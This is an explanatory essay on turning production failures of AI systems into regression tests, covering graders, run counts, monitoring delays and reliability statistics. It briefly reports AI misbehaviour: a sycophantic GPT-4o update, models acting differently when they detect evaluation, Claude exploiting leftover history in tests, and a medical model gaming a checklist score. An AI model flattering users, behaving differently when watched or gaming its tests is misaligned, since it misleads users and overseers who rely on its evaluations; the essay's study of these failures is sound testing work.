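# Regression tests built from production failures, and whether they are enough for AI systems

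## Testing before release, monitoring after it, and keeping old failures as tests

Regression testing means rerunning old tests on a new version of a system to check whether anything that used to work has broken. In AI development, many of these tests begin as real failures. For example, after a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy, an engineer stores the conversation with a rule for judging the answer, so that every later version has to get it right. *Continuous evals in CI*, course material from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recommends that the team responsible write a test after each incident and keep it in the collection. ("Evals" are evaluations, and CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic checking that runs when engineers change a system.)

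Users will find failures that no engineer would have thought of, and a developer that turns each one into a permanent test has to fix it only once. But if the developer relies on this instead of testing before release, its users are doing the testing, and some failures are too serious to allow even once. Anthropic does not treat the practice as a substitute for early testing. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, its engineers warn about teams that catch problems only after release and then create new ones while fixing them.

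### Terms

A system is in production when it runs for real users. Pre-deployment evaluation is any testing a developer does on a version before those users get it. Post-deployment monitoring is checking how the system behaves afterwards, through logs, automatic checks, complaints and incident reports. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines deployment as starting when a system goes into "at least partial working operation". By that definition, a trial on one percent of users is already deployment.

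A regression is behaviour that was acceptable in an earlier version but is not in a later one. A regression test is a stored case, usually a past failure, that engineers rerun on each new version, and a collection of these tests is a regression suite. A grader, which may be a few lines of code, another model or a person, checks whether each new output passes. Anthropic expects a regression suite to pass at close to 100%, since it holds tasks the system can already do. Its engineers keep those tasks separate from capability tests, where scores start low and leave room for progress.

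Ordinary software engineering uses a slightly wider definition. According to imbus' *regression testing*, a glossary entry that reproduces definitions from two standards bodies, the tests look for defects that a change has introduced or uncovered in unchanged parts of the software. According to a note on one of the definitions, whether a regression suite is sufficient depends on the thing being tested and on what the engineers changed in it, so a suite that is sufficient for a new button colour may be far too limited for a rewritten database.

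In a staged rollout, also called canarying, the developer releases a new version to a small share of users and widens the release only if no serious fault appears. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a defective version that fails on 20% of requests. Sending it only 5% of traffic, instead of all of it, reduces the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%. The developer can then roll back, returning users to the earlier version. Google Cloud advises engineers to have a rollback ready before any rollout.

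An A/B test also gives two groups of users two versions, but for a different purpose. *Standard Glossary of Terms Used in Software Testing* (Hamburg and Born, 2022) defines it as a statistical way to determine which of two systems performs better. According to *Canary Release*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, an A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance, whereas engineers want a canary rollout to finish in minutes or hours.

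Google's arithmetic assumes, as its engineers state, that noticing and undoing a fault takes about as long with a small release as with a full one. This is reasonable for a web server that returns error codes, but it may not be for a rare fault in a chatbot's answers. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a full release means a million conversations a day, and the developer recognises the pattern only after about 50 cases. Those 50 cases take half a day to occur at full release and ten days at 5% of traffic. The small release therefore does little to reduce exposure (the number of failures users meet before the developer notices and fixes the fault) before the developer recognises the pattern. It helps after that, while engineers look for the cause and prepare the rollback, because each further day adds 5 cases instead of 100.

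### A release process, as OpenAI described it in May 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published this account of its own review process days after withdrawing an update that had passed review even though it flattered users too much.

OpenAI ran each candidate model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Experienced staff also spent a good deal of time talking to each candidate, in sessions informally called "vibe checks", to catch what the automatic tests might miss.

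The safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also tested how the model answered high-stakes questions on topics like suicide and health. For models that might be frontier models, the company checked whether a release could help someone cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its weaknesses, for frontier models and risky new products. A routine update to an existing model might be neither a frontier model nor a risky new product.

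OpenAI's last step was an A/B test on a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI counted this test among its checks before deployment, but under the NIST definition it is already deployment, and any harm to the people in the test group is real.

Only the safety evaluations, including frontier checks and red teaming, were labelled "blocking". OpenAI also tested for hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to hold back a launch. Good offline scores and a favourable A/B test counted as reasons to go ahead. The people in charge could overrule the experts' impressions, as they did with the flattering update. OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds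 for stopping a launch. By the time of *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI had also begun to have unreleased models answer replayed conversations from real users.

The distinction between blocking and tracking also applies to regression suites. A test built from a past failure protects users only if someone has to act when a new version fails it. In Anthropic's course material, if a change to an agent's configuration lowers the pass rate, someone reviews the change before it goes in. If a team runs the same suite but only plots the results, regressions can still reach users.

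### What carries over from ordinary software

Software engineers have used regression suites for decades without claiming that tests are enough. Google's engineers write that even a fully automated release process will miss some defects until the software handles real traffic, because test environments differ from the real one and tests do not cover every scenario. Conventional programs, like AI systems, can therefore pass their tests and still fail in unforeseen ways. But regression testing works less well for systems built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude).

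One difficulty for regression testing is that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. This is partly by design, since the model normally picks each next word at random from a probability distribution. But according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods, some variation can persist even when the model always picks the most likely word, because of hardware and implementation details. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare this variation to flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed anything.

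Anthropic gives the example of an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. The probability that it passes three trials in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. By the same calculation, an unfixed fault that appears in one run out of four has about a 42% chance of going undetected in three reruns of its own regression test.

The tester of a payroll program can write down the right figure and compare the output with it. With a language model, many different answers to one question may be acceptable, and Huo and colleagues add that acceptability can depend on who is asking, such as a product manager or a technical lead. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) argues that this makes exact comparison with a stored answer unreliable. A strict grader can also reject acceptable answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark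 called CORE-Bench. A researcher at the company then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive set-up around the model, the score was 95%.

Ordinary software also has this problem, though to a different degree. Classic test-generation tools record what the code does now and assume that it is right. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which LLMs wrote tests from faulty code. The tests inherited the faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%. An engineer who stores a chatbot's current answer as the expected one makes the same mistake as the classic tools.

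The range of inputs is another difficulty. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that people can type anything into a chatbot, and that the reply depends on the earlier conversation, the state of the system and outside knowledge as well as on the latest message. Conventional programs also have more possible inputs than anyone could try, but their testers can measure which lines and branches of the code the tests have run. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for agents, and say that teams decide project by project when they have tested enough. A team with a suite of 500 past failures therefore has no standard way to measure how much of the system's behaviour the suite covers.

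Retraining probably causes the most trouble for regression suites. A programmer who edits one function can often tell which other parts of the program rely on it, but training adjusts numerical weights that the model uses for many tasks at once. Google's engineers advise releasing small, self-contained changes. When updating GPT-4o, however, OpenAI often tested many minor adjustments to training separately and then combined them in a single model.

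In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) measured how model updates change individual answers. They had five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 label online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where an update raised overall accuracy, at least one previously correct answer became wrong. Most of the regressions were not on borderline items, since 63.8% were on items that the model had labeled the same way in all of 20 repeated runs.

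Those models are obsolete and the task was narrow, so the 10.9% is no guide to a model of 2026. The pattern of an average improving while some users lose something that worked for them is more likely to last. Ma and colleagues concluded that a single failed case is poor evidence of a regression in an LLM, and that developers should test groups of related cases and flag a regression only when a group's score falls past a threshold. *CASPER* (2026) presents an automatic way to find such groups. This advice is hard to follow when developers write one test per incident, since one incident supplies only one case. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that providers sometimes update models without a new version number, so a company that builds on somebody else's model may not know that it has changed.

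### Three claims that need different evidence

The case for relying on failures found in production usually runs three claims together:

- A regression suite stops known failures from returning.
- Monitoring finds new failures.
- Monitoring finds them soon enough.

Someone could believe that a regression suite keeps old failures from returning but doubt that monitoring finds new ones. They could also believe that monitoring finds new failures, but too late.

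To test whether a suite stops known failures from returning, developers can fix a fault, store the case, update the model, and look for the same fault in wordings that the stored case does not contain. The result will depend on the grader, the number of reruns and how closely the next occurrence resembles the last, and even a perfect result would cover only known failures.

Finding out whether monitoring catches new failures requires studying live systems, but there is a good argument that it must catch some. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment, when users change their habits in response to the system or use it in ways the developer never planned. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may act differently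 in real use.

But failures in production can go unnoticed. Anthropic's engineers write that monitoring catches problems that artificial tests miss, but that its signals are noisy and lack ground truth for grading. They also describe user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Users who believe a subtly wrong answer have no reason to complain. Comparing what monitoring flagged with what a thorough independent search of the same traffic found would give good evidence of how much monitoring misses. Rao and colleagues describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring as still at an early stage.

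Whether monitoring finds failures soon enough depends on the detection delay and on how much damage the failures do in that time. The detection delay is the time between the first occurrence of a failure and its recognition by someone able to act on it. Repair takes more time, and Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the developer of a live system has to correct it too quickly to retrain it fully. Rolling back to an earlier version is faster, but it only helps if that version does not have the same fault.

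How long a delay is tolerable depends on the harm. Little is lost if a model writes overly long answers for three days before the developer fixes it. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records, the damage is immediate, so faster monitoring would not save them, and a new regression test helps only later customers. For failures of that kind, the developer has to find the fault before release or limit the agent's permissions.

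## How a production failure becomes a regression test

Suppose an online shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 for orders placed on or after 1 March. On 20 April, a customer asks the shop's chatbot whether she can still return a coat she ordered 45 days earlier, on 6 March. The chatbot tells her she has 60 days. She sends the coat back, the warehouse refuses it, and she complains. The shop's engineers can then follow steps that practitioners recommend for real systems.

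### Making the failure happen again

The engineers start with the trace, the stored record of the interaction. *AI Evals*, a guide based on questions from a course for engineers and product managers, counts every message, tool call and retrieved document as part of it. Here the retrieved documents explain much of the failure, because the assistant's search returned both the old policy page and the new one. The shop can't just delete the old page, since orders from February still fall under it. A log with only the question and the answer would not have shown that the search returned both pages. The engineers also need to know which versions were running. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how engineers recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and configuration for every test run of a system that weeds out false alarms about leaked passwords and keys.

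The trace also contains the customer's name, address and order number. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that removes such details during recording, before anything reaches the test repository. *AI Evals* also recommends redacting before storage, but warns that redaction tools miss some details and that editing a trace can destroy the behaviour under study. If the shop's tool blanks out every date, including the order date, the trace will no longer reproduce the fault. So the engineers invent a new name and order number but keep the dates.

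They then rerun the conversation 50 times with the same model, the same prompt and the same two pages. Twelve replies quote the 60-day rule, a failure rate of 24%. (With only 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 14% to 37%.) If they had rerun it only once, they would have had a 76% chance of seeing a correct answer, and someone might have closed the complaint as impossible to reproduce.

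Next the engineers shorten the conversation by deleting the customer's earlier messages about delivery and sizes, one at a time, and checking whether the fault still occurs. A single rerun without the fault is weak evidence that the deleted message mattered, because at a 24% failure rate it takes 11 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. They end up with one question, an order date, a fixed date for "today" and the two policy pages. This version costs less to run and won't break when somebody rewrites the delivery information. But a deletion may have lowered the failure rate without removing the fault, so it makes sense to keep the full conversation as a second case.

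### Covering the class of failure

If the coat conversation is the only test, an engineer can make it pass by adding a line to the prompt about orders from 6 March. That line wouldn't fix the broader fault, which is that the assistant applies a rule that doesn't cover the customer's order.

*AI Evals* recommends writing variants by first choosing a few ways requests can differ, such as the order date, the item and how the customer asks. Someone on the team writes about 20 combinations by hand, for instance "7 March, boots, customer insists on 60 days". A model then produces more combinations and, in a separate step, turns each into a customer's message. The guide says separating the two steps keeps the messages from all sounding alike. It also cautions that invented messages can't show how common a failure is among real users.

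Some variants should require the old rule. A customer who ordered on 25 February and writes on 20 April is on day 54 of 60, and the right answer is yes. Without cases like this, an assistant that tells everybody "30 days" would pass the whole set. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its chatbot. Its engineers needed tests for questions where the model should search and for questions it should answer from memory, and they needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

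Huo and colleagues point to metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks a relation between answers instead of comparing each answer with stored text. For example, the shop's answer should stay the same if the coat is swapped for boots, but it should change if the order date moves from 6 March to 25 February. A group of variants also gives developers the related cases that Ma and colleagues wanted them to judge together.

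The expected answers have to come from the refund policy, not from the assistant's current replies, and someone who knows the policy has to check them. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* describes an experiment in which researchers put 60,780 artificial faults into 145 past code changes and had language models write tests for the changes, as if a developer accepted the tests unread. The tests required the wrong result for between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, more than they exposed. Anthropic's engineers suggest asking whether two experts would independently give the same verdict on a case. If the shop's staff disagree about an order placed late on 28 February and paid for on 1 March, the case should wait until they have settled the policy.

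### Choosing a grader and checking it

The crudest grader would fail any reply that contains "60". It would fail the correct reply "the 60-day window no longer covers your order" and pass the incorrect reply "you have two months". Anthropic advises using code to grade where possible and a model where necessary, with people checking the model. Code works well when there is a result to inspect. If the assistant could issue refunds, for example, a script could check the database for one. For written replies, the shop uses a second model, known as an LLM judge, and asks it only whether the reply applies the rule that covers the order. *AI Evals* recommends a pass/fail verdict and a separate judge for each kind of failure.

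The judge needs testing too. The guide suggests having an expert label 100 to 200 replies for each kind of failure. The team can show 10–20% of them to the judge as examples, use 40–45% to improve its instructions, and save the rest for one final check. The team should measure separately how many bad replies the judge catches and how many good replies it passes.

A judge can have a high agreement rate and still be useless. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) give a constructed example of 100 medical notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that misses all five still agrees with the clinicians on the other 95. They also cite a study of a paediatric decision-support system in which LLM judges with a pass/fail prompt passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Omissions seem especially hard to catch. In another study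 they cite, judges could barely distinguish an intact clinical note from the same note with a fact removed, though checking each fact separately helped somewhat. If the shop's assistant starts leaving out the return deadline, a judge asked only whether the reply is correct may not catch it.

Suppose the shop's judge catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. Over 20 runs of a version with no fault, the judge has a 33% chance of failing at least one good reply.

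### How many runs, and how many failures to allow

The engineers add an instruction to check the order date before choosing a rule, rerun the coat case 50 times and see no failures. If the fault still occurred in 24% of runs, the chance of 50 runs without a failure would be about one in a million. So the change made the fault rarer, but may not have removed it.

If a fault still causes failures in 5% of runs, 20 runs will all pass about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The team needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

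| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that 20 runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.4% | 11 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

These figures assume independent runs and a perfect grader. If a fault occurs in 5% of runs and the grader misses one bad reply in five, it flags only 4% of runs, so the test needs 74 runs instead of 59.

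Requiring every run to pass is too strict for behaviour that was never perfect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 10 to 50 runs of each task and a pass threshold that depends on the stakes. A task that should succeed 90% of the time might need to pass in at least 80% of runs, and a safety-critical task in all of them. However, the 80% threshold often misses a drop in reliability. With 20 runs, a version that still succeeds 90% of the time meets the threshold 96% of the time, but a version that has dropped to 80% also meets it 63% of the time.

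Detecting a ten-point drop reliably takes many more runs. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates about 100 per task for a 90% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate. That figure fits a fall from 90% to 80% if the team already knows the old version's pass rate precisely. If the team has to measure both versions, the standard formula gives roughly 200 runs of each. Bhardwaj calculates that one check of 50 tasks, with 100 runs per task, would cost $25,000–75,000 for complex agents at $5–15 per run.

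He proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide, and a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. In his own experiments, the sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%. Nobody else appears to have replicated that figure, but stopping early is an old and well-understood method, so some saving is likely.

Large suites have the opposite problem. If a team has 200 tests and each fails by chance 1% of the time, at least one will fail in about 87% of releases with nothing wrong (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Software companies dealt with this problem long before they tested chatbots. In 2016, Google required all of a project's tests to pass before release, even though about 1.5% of its test runs were flaky. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) describes a system that retries a failed test and marks the failure as flaky if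 the same code then passes.

Retrying failed tests is a bad remedy for the shop, because a test that catches a fault in 24% of replies will usually pass on the second run. If the team blocks a release only when a test fails twice in a row, it blocks 2% of sound releases instead of 87%, but it catches the refund fault only 6% of the time. Google's engineers wrote of ordinary software that when the randomness comes from the product itself, ignoring the test means ignoring a real bug. But if the team keeps a test that fails at random, engineers stop trusting it.

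Running each test more times helps. The shop could run each of the 200 tests 20 times, which would take 4,000 runs, and block a release when any test fails three or more times. It would then block 18% of sound releases and catch the 24% fault 89% of the time, but it would miss a fault in 5% of replies 92% of the time. The team therefore probably shouldn't use one threshold for the whole suite. It can tolerate a few failures on the tone of a reply, and run a small set of serious cases many more times, with any failure stopping the release until a person has read the reply.

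### What sets off a run

In ordinary software, a change to the code triggers the tests. But the shop's assistant can start giving different answers without a code change, because someone in customer service has edited a policy page. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) recommends rerunning the regression suite when the model or its provider changes, when the prompt templates or the ranking of search results change, and after major updates to the documents. Changes to tools should also trigger a rerun. If the order lookup switches from American to British dates, the assistant may read 6 March as 3 June.

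The suite should also run on a schedule to catch unannounced model updates, as Anthropic's course material recommends. GitHub's engineers changed one major thing at a time so they could tell what had caused a regression. For example, they tested a new prompt and a new model separately before combining them.

Running every test on every code change would be slow and expensive. With 30 variants and 20 runs each, the refund fault alone needs 600 replies and 600 judge verdicts, and a programmer who has fixed a typo on the checkout page shouldn't have to wait for them. According to *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), an article from *AI Evals*, test sets for routine code changes are small, often a hundred or so examples, each chosen deliberately. The article recommends code checks over LLM judges for these sets. On every change, the shop could check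 that its search still returns the current policy page, which takes no model call. It could generate the 600 replies only when the model, prompt or policy changes.

Grading every live conversation would cost too much, and nobody has written down the right answers for them. So the team has a judge grade a sample afterwards, without delaying the customer. When this reveals a new kind of failure, the team adds representative examples to the small test set.

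### Agents whose surroundings have changed

Suppose the shop's assistant can issue refunds itself. On 20 April it looks up the order, reads the wrong policy page and refunds the coat. When the engineers rerun the trace in May, the order is already marked "refunded", so the assistant stops at the first step, before it reaches the fault. Chawla and Koul give this change in state as one of three reasons agent failures are hard to reproduce. The others are variation in the model's output and retries that change the number of steps in a run.

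Their tool records the input and output each time the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides where to go next. In a full replay, each of these points returns its recorded output. The run then repeats exactly, without a model call, but the repaired refund tool never runs. So the engineers run some points live and replay the rest from the record. For the coat, they would replay the model's original request for a refund and run the refund tool live, with its new check on the order date. They should do this on a copy of the payment system, since a live tool can send real money.

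Chawla and Koul tested six incidents by replaying part of each recorded run and running the rest live. In one incident, an agent received a request for about $1,000 of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, the partly live test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. A test that replayed everything failed on both, because it returned the recorded bad result regardless of what the repaired code did. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and used simple stand-ins for the models, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would catch.

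They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools to see which ones the tests would detect. The tests detected 51, including every alteration that would have let the recorded unsafe action through. No test built from those recordings could have detected 110 of the 141 missed alterations, for example because each recording covers only one path and the recorded input never reached the altered code.

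Replay works best when the change is in the code around the model. If the model itself has changed, it has to run live, and it may look up something the old agent didn't, so there is no recorded answer to return. The engineers then have to restore the database and the clock to 20 April, or have another model simulate the missing tool replies. They also need to clear out what each run leaves behind before starting the next. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history that earlier attempts had left in the code repository.

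### How a suite loses its value

Engineers call a suite saturated when every version passes all its tests. Anthropic keeps every incident's test and expects nearly all of them to pass, while *AI Evals* regards a test that always passes as less useful and suggests running it less often or retiring it, especially if it needs an expensive judge. Both can be right, because a test that has passed on 50 versions doesn't help a team choose between the 51st and the 52nd but can still catch a fault that comes back. The decision should depend on how bad the fault would be and what the test costs. A code check that costs almost nothing can stay forever, while the team could save the 600 replies about refunds for a run before each new model.

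Other test cases become outdated. By the end of April, every February order is past its 60-day window, so the shop can delete the old policy page and retire the variants that require the old rule. If the shop later shortens the window to 14 days, an assistant that correctly follows the new policy will fail some of the remaining tests. Someone has to be responsible for the suite and notice when this happens. Zhou notes that fixed sets of adversarial prompts also become outdated as models and usage change, and recommends adding new ones regularly.

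The grader can change while the test cases stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three judge models gave the same machine-learning research proposals. One new version was more lenient than its predecessor by about a third of a standard deviation. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. The same model could still tell good code reviews from bad ones, so a team can't assume that a judge that works on one task will work on another. These judges gave scores on a scale, but a pass/fail judge could plausibly have the same problem and pass every case in a regression suite, which would look like complete success.

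Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial calls on known examples before switching to a new judge. If the new judge's scores bunch together, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples in a different order, the team has to rescore the old material. If all the scores have only shifted, the team can adjust for the shift.

A judge that runs on another company's servers can also change without warning. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items with human labels. Since the items and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in those scores must come from the judge. This method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs. The usual practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. The shop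 can use its 150 or so labelled refund replies this way. But as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, fixed cases can't show whether the judge copes with new kinds of request, so people still need to read some fresh conversations.

A developer can also train on the tests, and a pass is then only weak evidence of how the system handles other cases. This can happen without retraining the model. If the shop's engineers try 40 prompts and keep the one that scores best on the refund cases, they have selected for performance on those cases and for errors the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which developers trained a medical model on a score totaled from a checklist. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the points with extra advice. By physicians' criteria not used in training, its answers were less appropriate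 than the untrained model's.

Some of this is unavoidable, because the point of storing a failure is to fix it. The coat conversation can show whether the repair still works for that conversation. To test the repair on the whole class, the engineers have to set some variants aside before starting and not look at them while they work. Once they read a failure from that reserve and adjust the prompt, those cases stop being independent too. Abou Mrad and colleagues say that swapping in new cases doesn't solve this on its own. They want release decisions to be based on cases that played no part in choosing the version, or on a protocol fixed in advance that limits how much developers learn from repeated tests.

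## What probability theory says about failures not yet seen

Even a suite that developers have never trained on covers only failures somebody has already seen. Probability theory sets limits on how much developers can learn about the others, whether by testing before release or by monitoring real use afterwards, but it can't identify those failures.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 prompts through a new model and finds no failures. If the model fails on each prompt independently with probability p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants to know how large p could be without making a clean test very surprising. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance, so the developer solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.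 It gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, which is about 0.03% for 10,000 prompts.

For 10,000 prompts the bound is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. A model with that failure rate and ten million conversations a day would fail 3,000 times daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't tell which from the test. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 prompts without a failure. OpenAI's replayed conversations have the same limit, since any finite number of them will usually miss a sufficiently rare failure.

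The calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses one in five, the bound rises to about 1 in 2,700. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users will type. If all 10,000 are single questions, finding no failures is not evidence about failures that occur only after an hour of conversation.

Engineers choose the cases in a regression suite because they failed before, so the suite is not a random sample of use. A team whose system passes 500 of these cases therefore can't claim 3/500 as an upper bound on the failure rate users will experience. Red teams also choose their cases, looking where they expect trouble. They find failures faster than random sampling would, but if they find none, that result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

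### Lessons from aircraft software

Software engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. A typical requirement was a failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

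Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

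A chatbot developer has an advantage here, because it can run many conversations in parallel instead of waiting for them to happen in real time. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether engineers can trust the test set-up and the "oracle", their word for whatever decides if an output is correct. For a chatbot, the oracle is the grader. A large developer can probably afford to generate three million replies, but grading them all reliably is much harder.

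In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that the program will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half.

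The same formula works for conversations. After 10,000 clean prompts, the chance of a first day of ten million conversations without a failure is 0.1%. Someone with good reason to expect a very low failure rate would be more optimistic. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that when the target is a thousand times longer than the test, the observer has to believe more or less from the start that the system will meet it, and the test adds very little to that belief.

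They also found that repairs bring diminishing returns. In one command and control system, testers had recorded 40 failures after 6,380 units of running time, and they could then expect the program to run for about 289 units before its next failure. By the 130th failure, they had run the program for nearly 12 times as long, but the expected run had grown only 3.7 times, to 1,054 units. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing each one helps less.

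Some faults cause errors too rarely for testers to expect to catch them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software, which found that about a third of the faults in large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If 10,000 customers run such a program continuously, each of these faults will affect somebody about twice a year.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance comes from a small number of frequent ones that engineers find early. He thought the typical user of mature software would be better off if engineers left most other faults alone until they caused trouble, partly because fixes introduce new errors. This is a good argument for learning from use, as long as users can tolerate the trouble.

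Littlewood and Strigini worried more about the fixes, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They pointed out that engineers can be confident in a repaired program only after running it for a long time without a failure from the fix. A clean record from before an update is even weaker evidence for a language model, because retraining can change answers unrelated to the fault.

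### How many of the next failures will be new

After release, the developer can use its log of real failures to estimate how often new types of failure will appear. Suppose the log contains 400 failures, sorted by type, and 60 of them are the only example of their type. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is that about 15% (60/400) of the next failures will be of types that aren't in the log.

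This is because 60 of the 400 failures in the log are each the only one of their type. If the order of the log were shuffled, the last failure would have a 15% chance of being a new type, and the next failure to come in has about the same chance. With a log of this size, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way, depending on how many types occurred exactly twice.

The estimate doesn't show how many unseen types exist or how bad they are. The missing 15% could consist of three types or 3,000, and one of them could be an agent deleting a customer's records.

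It does give a rough upper limit on what a regression suite can achieve. If the 400 failures came from a million conversations, unseen types account for about 60 failures per million. If engineers fixed every known type perfectly and nothing else changed, the failure rate would fall from 400 per million to about 60. The suite would catch none of the remaining failures, because they would all be of unseen types.

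The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its log. The online shop could file all wrong answers about returns as one type, which would leave few types that appear only once. Separating misread dates from confusion about sale items would give it more types and a higher estimate. For planning repairs, it makes sense to define a type as the cases that one fix would cure.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the system stays the same. An update changes the system and, as Ma and colleagues found, can break answers that used to be right, so the developer has to start counting again. If it logs five failures on the first day, all of different types, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 100%, but an estimate from five failures is too uncertain to be useful. A developer that takes six weeks to log 400 failures and updates its model every month never gets a good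 estimate for the version it is running.

It also assumes a stable mix of users. A chatbot that opens to schoolchildren, or attracts people trying to break it, will get requests unlike those in its old log. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use measurements from one environment to predict reliability in another.

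Finally, the developer has to notice every failure or an unbiased sample of them. If the log consists of complaints, the 15% applies to the next complaints. A type of error that users never recognise, such as a plausible but wrong drug dose, may be common yet never appear in the log, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

### How many users a rare failure reaches

A failure that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations happens 100 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. If the developer reviews 1% of conversations, the sample contains one of these failures a day on average. Reviewers who recognise 80% of the failures they look at would then spot 0.8 cases a day. If someone has to see ten cases to realise that they form a pattern, recognition takes 12.5 days on average, and by then 1,250 users have encountered the failure. With so few sightings, the tenth could easily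 come after 7 days or after 20.

Now suppose the developer first releases the model to 1% of users and reviews the same number of conversations as before. These users have only 100,000 conversations a day, so the developer can review all of them. The failure happens once a day, and the reviewers again spot 0.8 cases a day. The developer still takes 12.5 days to recognize the failure, but by then only 12 or 13 users have encountered it.

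| Release | Conversations per day | Reviewed per day | Days until ten sightings | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, 1% reviewed | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 12.5 | 1,250 |
| 1% of users, all reviewed | 100,000 | 100,000 | 12.5 | about 12 |
| 1% of users, 1% reviewed | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

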